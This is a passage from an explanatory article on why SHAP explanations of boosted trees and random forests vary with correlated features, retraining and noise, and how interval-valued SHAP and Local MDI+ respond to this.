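The problem is small in the linear simulations and severe in the breast cancer data, where 21 pairs of features have correlations above 0.9. Many of these features, such as the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, measure almost the same thing. The repeated runs on each real dataset used the same data, so the low agreement of 0.376 comes entirely from choices made in training.

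The very large model is weaker evidence for first-mover bias than it seems, because part of its instability probably comes from a poor fit. It was the least stable model even without correlated features, and its prediction errors in the linear simulations were about 20% to 26% larger than the tuned model's.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from explaining a single boosted model, not from SHAP itself. If a model uses radius and does not use perimeter, an explanation that gives radius most of the credit is correct. Averaging over many models is useful for learning which measurements are related to cancer. It is less suitable for explaining one patient's diagnosis or one applicant's rejection, because at most one of those models made the decision.

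### Different explanations for the same decision

Hwang and colleagues coined the term "explanation multiplicity" for the existence of several valid but substantially different SHAP explanations for one decision. Caraker and colleagues report that the 2026 study by Hwang and colleagues separates variation caused by training from variation caused by the explanation method. The study also found that the amount of variation depends on the measure used, because the values can stay almost the same while the top features change.

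Retraining a model can reverse the ranking of features even when their SHAP values barely change. For example, fever, cough and headache might have values of 10.2, 10.0 and 9.8 before retraining, and 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 afterward. A lender who reports only the main reason for a rejection could likewise give a different reason after retraining, even if the values are nearly the same. Reporting features with similar values as tied would avoid this.

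Of TreeSHAP's two versions, only the one that uses background data can add random variation of its own, by drawing new reference rows. With either version, retraining the model several times shows how much each feature's values vary across models. Caraker and colleagues' Feature Stability Index divides this variation by the feature's average importance. In the breast cancer data, the index was about 0.9 to 1.0 even for the most important features, so their values varied across models by about as much as their average size.

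### Giving each SHAP value a range

Retraining doesn't suit hospitals that have already studied and approved a tree's structure. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the structure fixed and examines how far the SHAP values could move if the training data had contained a few more cases with unknown outcomes.

If n of the N training patients in a leaf have the disease, the leaf predicts a probability of n/N. Adding m patients with unknown outcomes gives a range from n/(N + m), if none has the disease, to (n + m)/(N + m), if all do. A leaf with 20 cases among 60 patients predicts 33.3%, and one extra patient turns this into a range from 32.8% to 34.4%.

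SHAP values are linear in the leaf predictions if the probability of reaching each leaf stays fixed. The lowest and highest possible values therefore come from placing the extra patients in the leaves where they have the most effect. Zhu and colleagues show how to find these placements without trying every possible one, and extend the method to random forests and Banzhaf values.

Take the fever-first tree for the 100 patients with linked symptoms, and suppose that 32 of the 40 patients with both symptoms have the disease and nobody else does. Under the marginal expectation, the SHAP value of fever for a patient with both symptoms is

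0.3 × (both symptoms) + 0.2 × (fever only) − 0.5 × (no fever)

where each bracket is the leaf's predicted probability. With predictions of 80%, 0% and 0%, this gives 24 percentage points, as before. One extra patient with an unknown outcome could lower the value to 23.0 by having the disease without a fever, or raise it to 25.8 by having the disease with only a fever. The larger change comes from the fever-only leaf, because it has just ten patients.

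These ranges show whether an explanation depends on small leaves, but they don't cover the instability that Caraker and colleagues studied. A retrained tree might test other features or use different thresholds, which could move the SHAP values well outside these ranges.

### Credit for noise

SHAP values add up to the prediction even when the prediction reflects only noise. Suppose the outcome is a coin toss, unrelated to any feature, and a random forest grows its trees until every leaf contains a single outcome. Each tree trains on a random sample of the rows, and a given row appears in the samples of about 63% of the trees. Those trees reproduce the row's outcome, and the rest are right half the time on average. For a training row with a positive outcome, the forest predicts a probability of about 0.63 × 100% + 0.37 × 50% = 82% that the outcome is positive.

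The baseline is 50%, so the features share 32 percentage points of credit, although none of them predicts anything. The forest's predictions for new rows average 50%. Caraker and colleagues compute SHAP values on rows they didn't use for training, because training rows inflate the values of memorised features.

The values for the training rows still correctly describe the forest, which did use noise to make its predictions. Computing the values on new rows reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since an overfitted model also responds to noise there. A better check is to divide the loss on new rows among the features, as Lundberg and colleagues did for the hospital model, because a noise feature can reduce that loss only by chance.

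### Looking for the signal in the data

In *Local MDI+*, Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) try to find the features that really predict the outcome for a given row. Their method starts from the fact that a decision tree is equivalent to a linear regression with one column for each split. Each column takes one value for rows that go left at its split, another for rows that go right, and zero for rows that never reach it.

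Local MDI+ adds the original features to this regression as columns, so smooth trends don't have to be built from many steps. It also includes the rows that a forest leaves out when it trains each tree, and it penalises large coefficients, which reduces the influence of splits that fit noise. To score a feature for a row, it multiplies the value in each of the feature's columns by that column's coefficient, adds the products, and averages the totals over all the trees.

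Liang and colleagues compared Local MDI+ with TreeSHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model around each prediction) and an older method based on gain. On 12 real datasets, they kept only the features that each method ranked highest and measured how well these predicted the outcome. Local MDI+ improved predictive performance by 10% on average over the existing methods. Its rankings also changed the least when they retrained the models with different random seeds.

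This is good evidence that Local MDI+ is better at finding predictive features, but TreeSHAP has a different purpose. Local MDI+ explains a new regression built from the forest's splits, so its scores don't have to add up to the forest's prediction. If a forest has overfitted, Local MDI+ is designed to filter out the noise, whereas TreeSHAP includes it because the forest uses it. Someone checking a deployed model needs to see that noise, but a biologist looking for disease genes doesn't. Liang and colleagues also criticise TreeSHAP for ignoring the model's internal structure and relying on unstable perturbations. These criticisms don't apply to the path-dependent version, which uses only the tree and the row being explained.

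Without the three changes, the regression would give the Saabas values. Local MDI+ is therefore a corrected form of the Saabas method, which TreeSHAP replaced. The corrections deal with noise and smooth trends, but they don't guarantee consistency.
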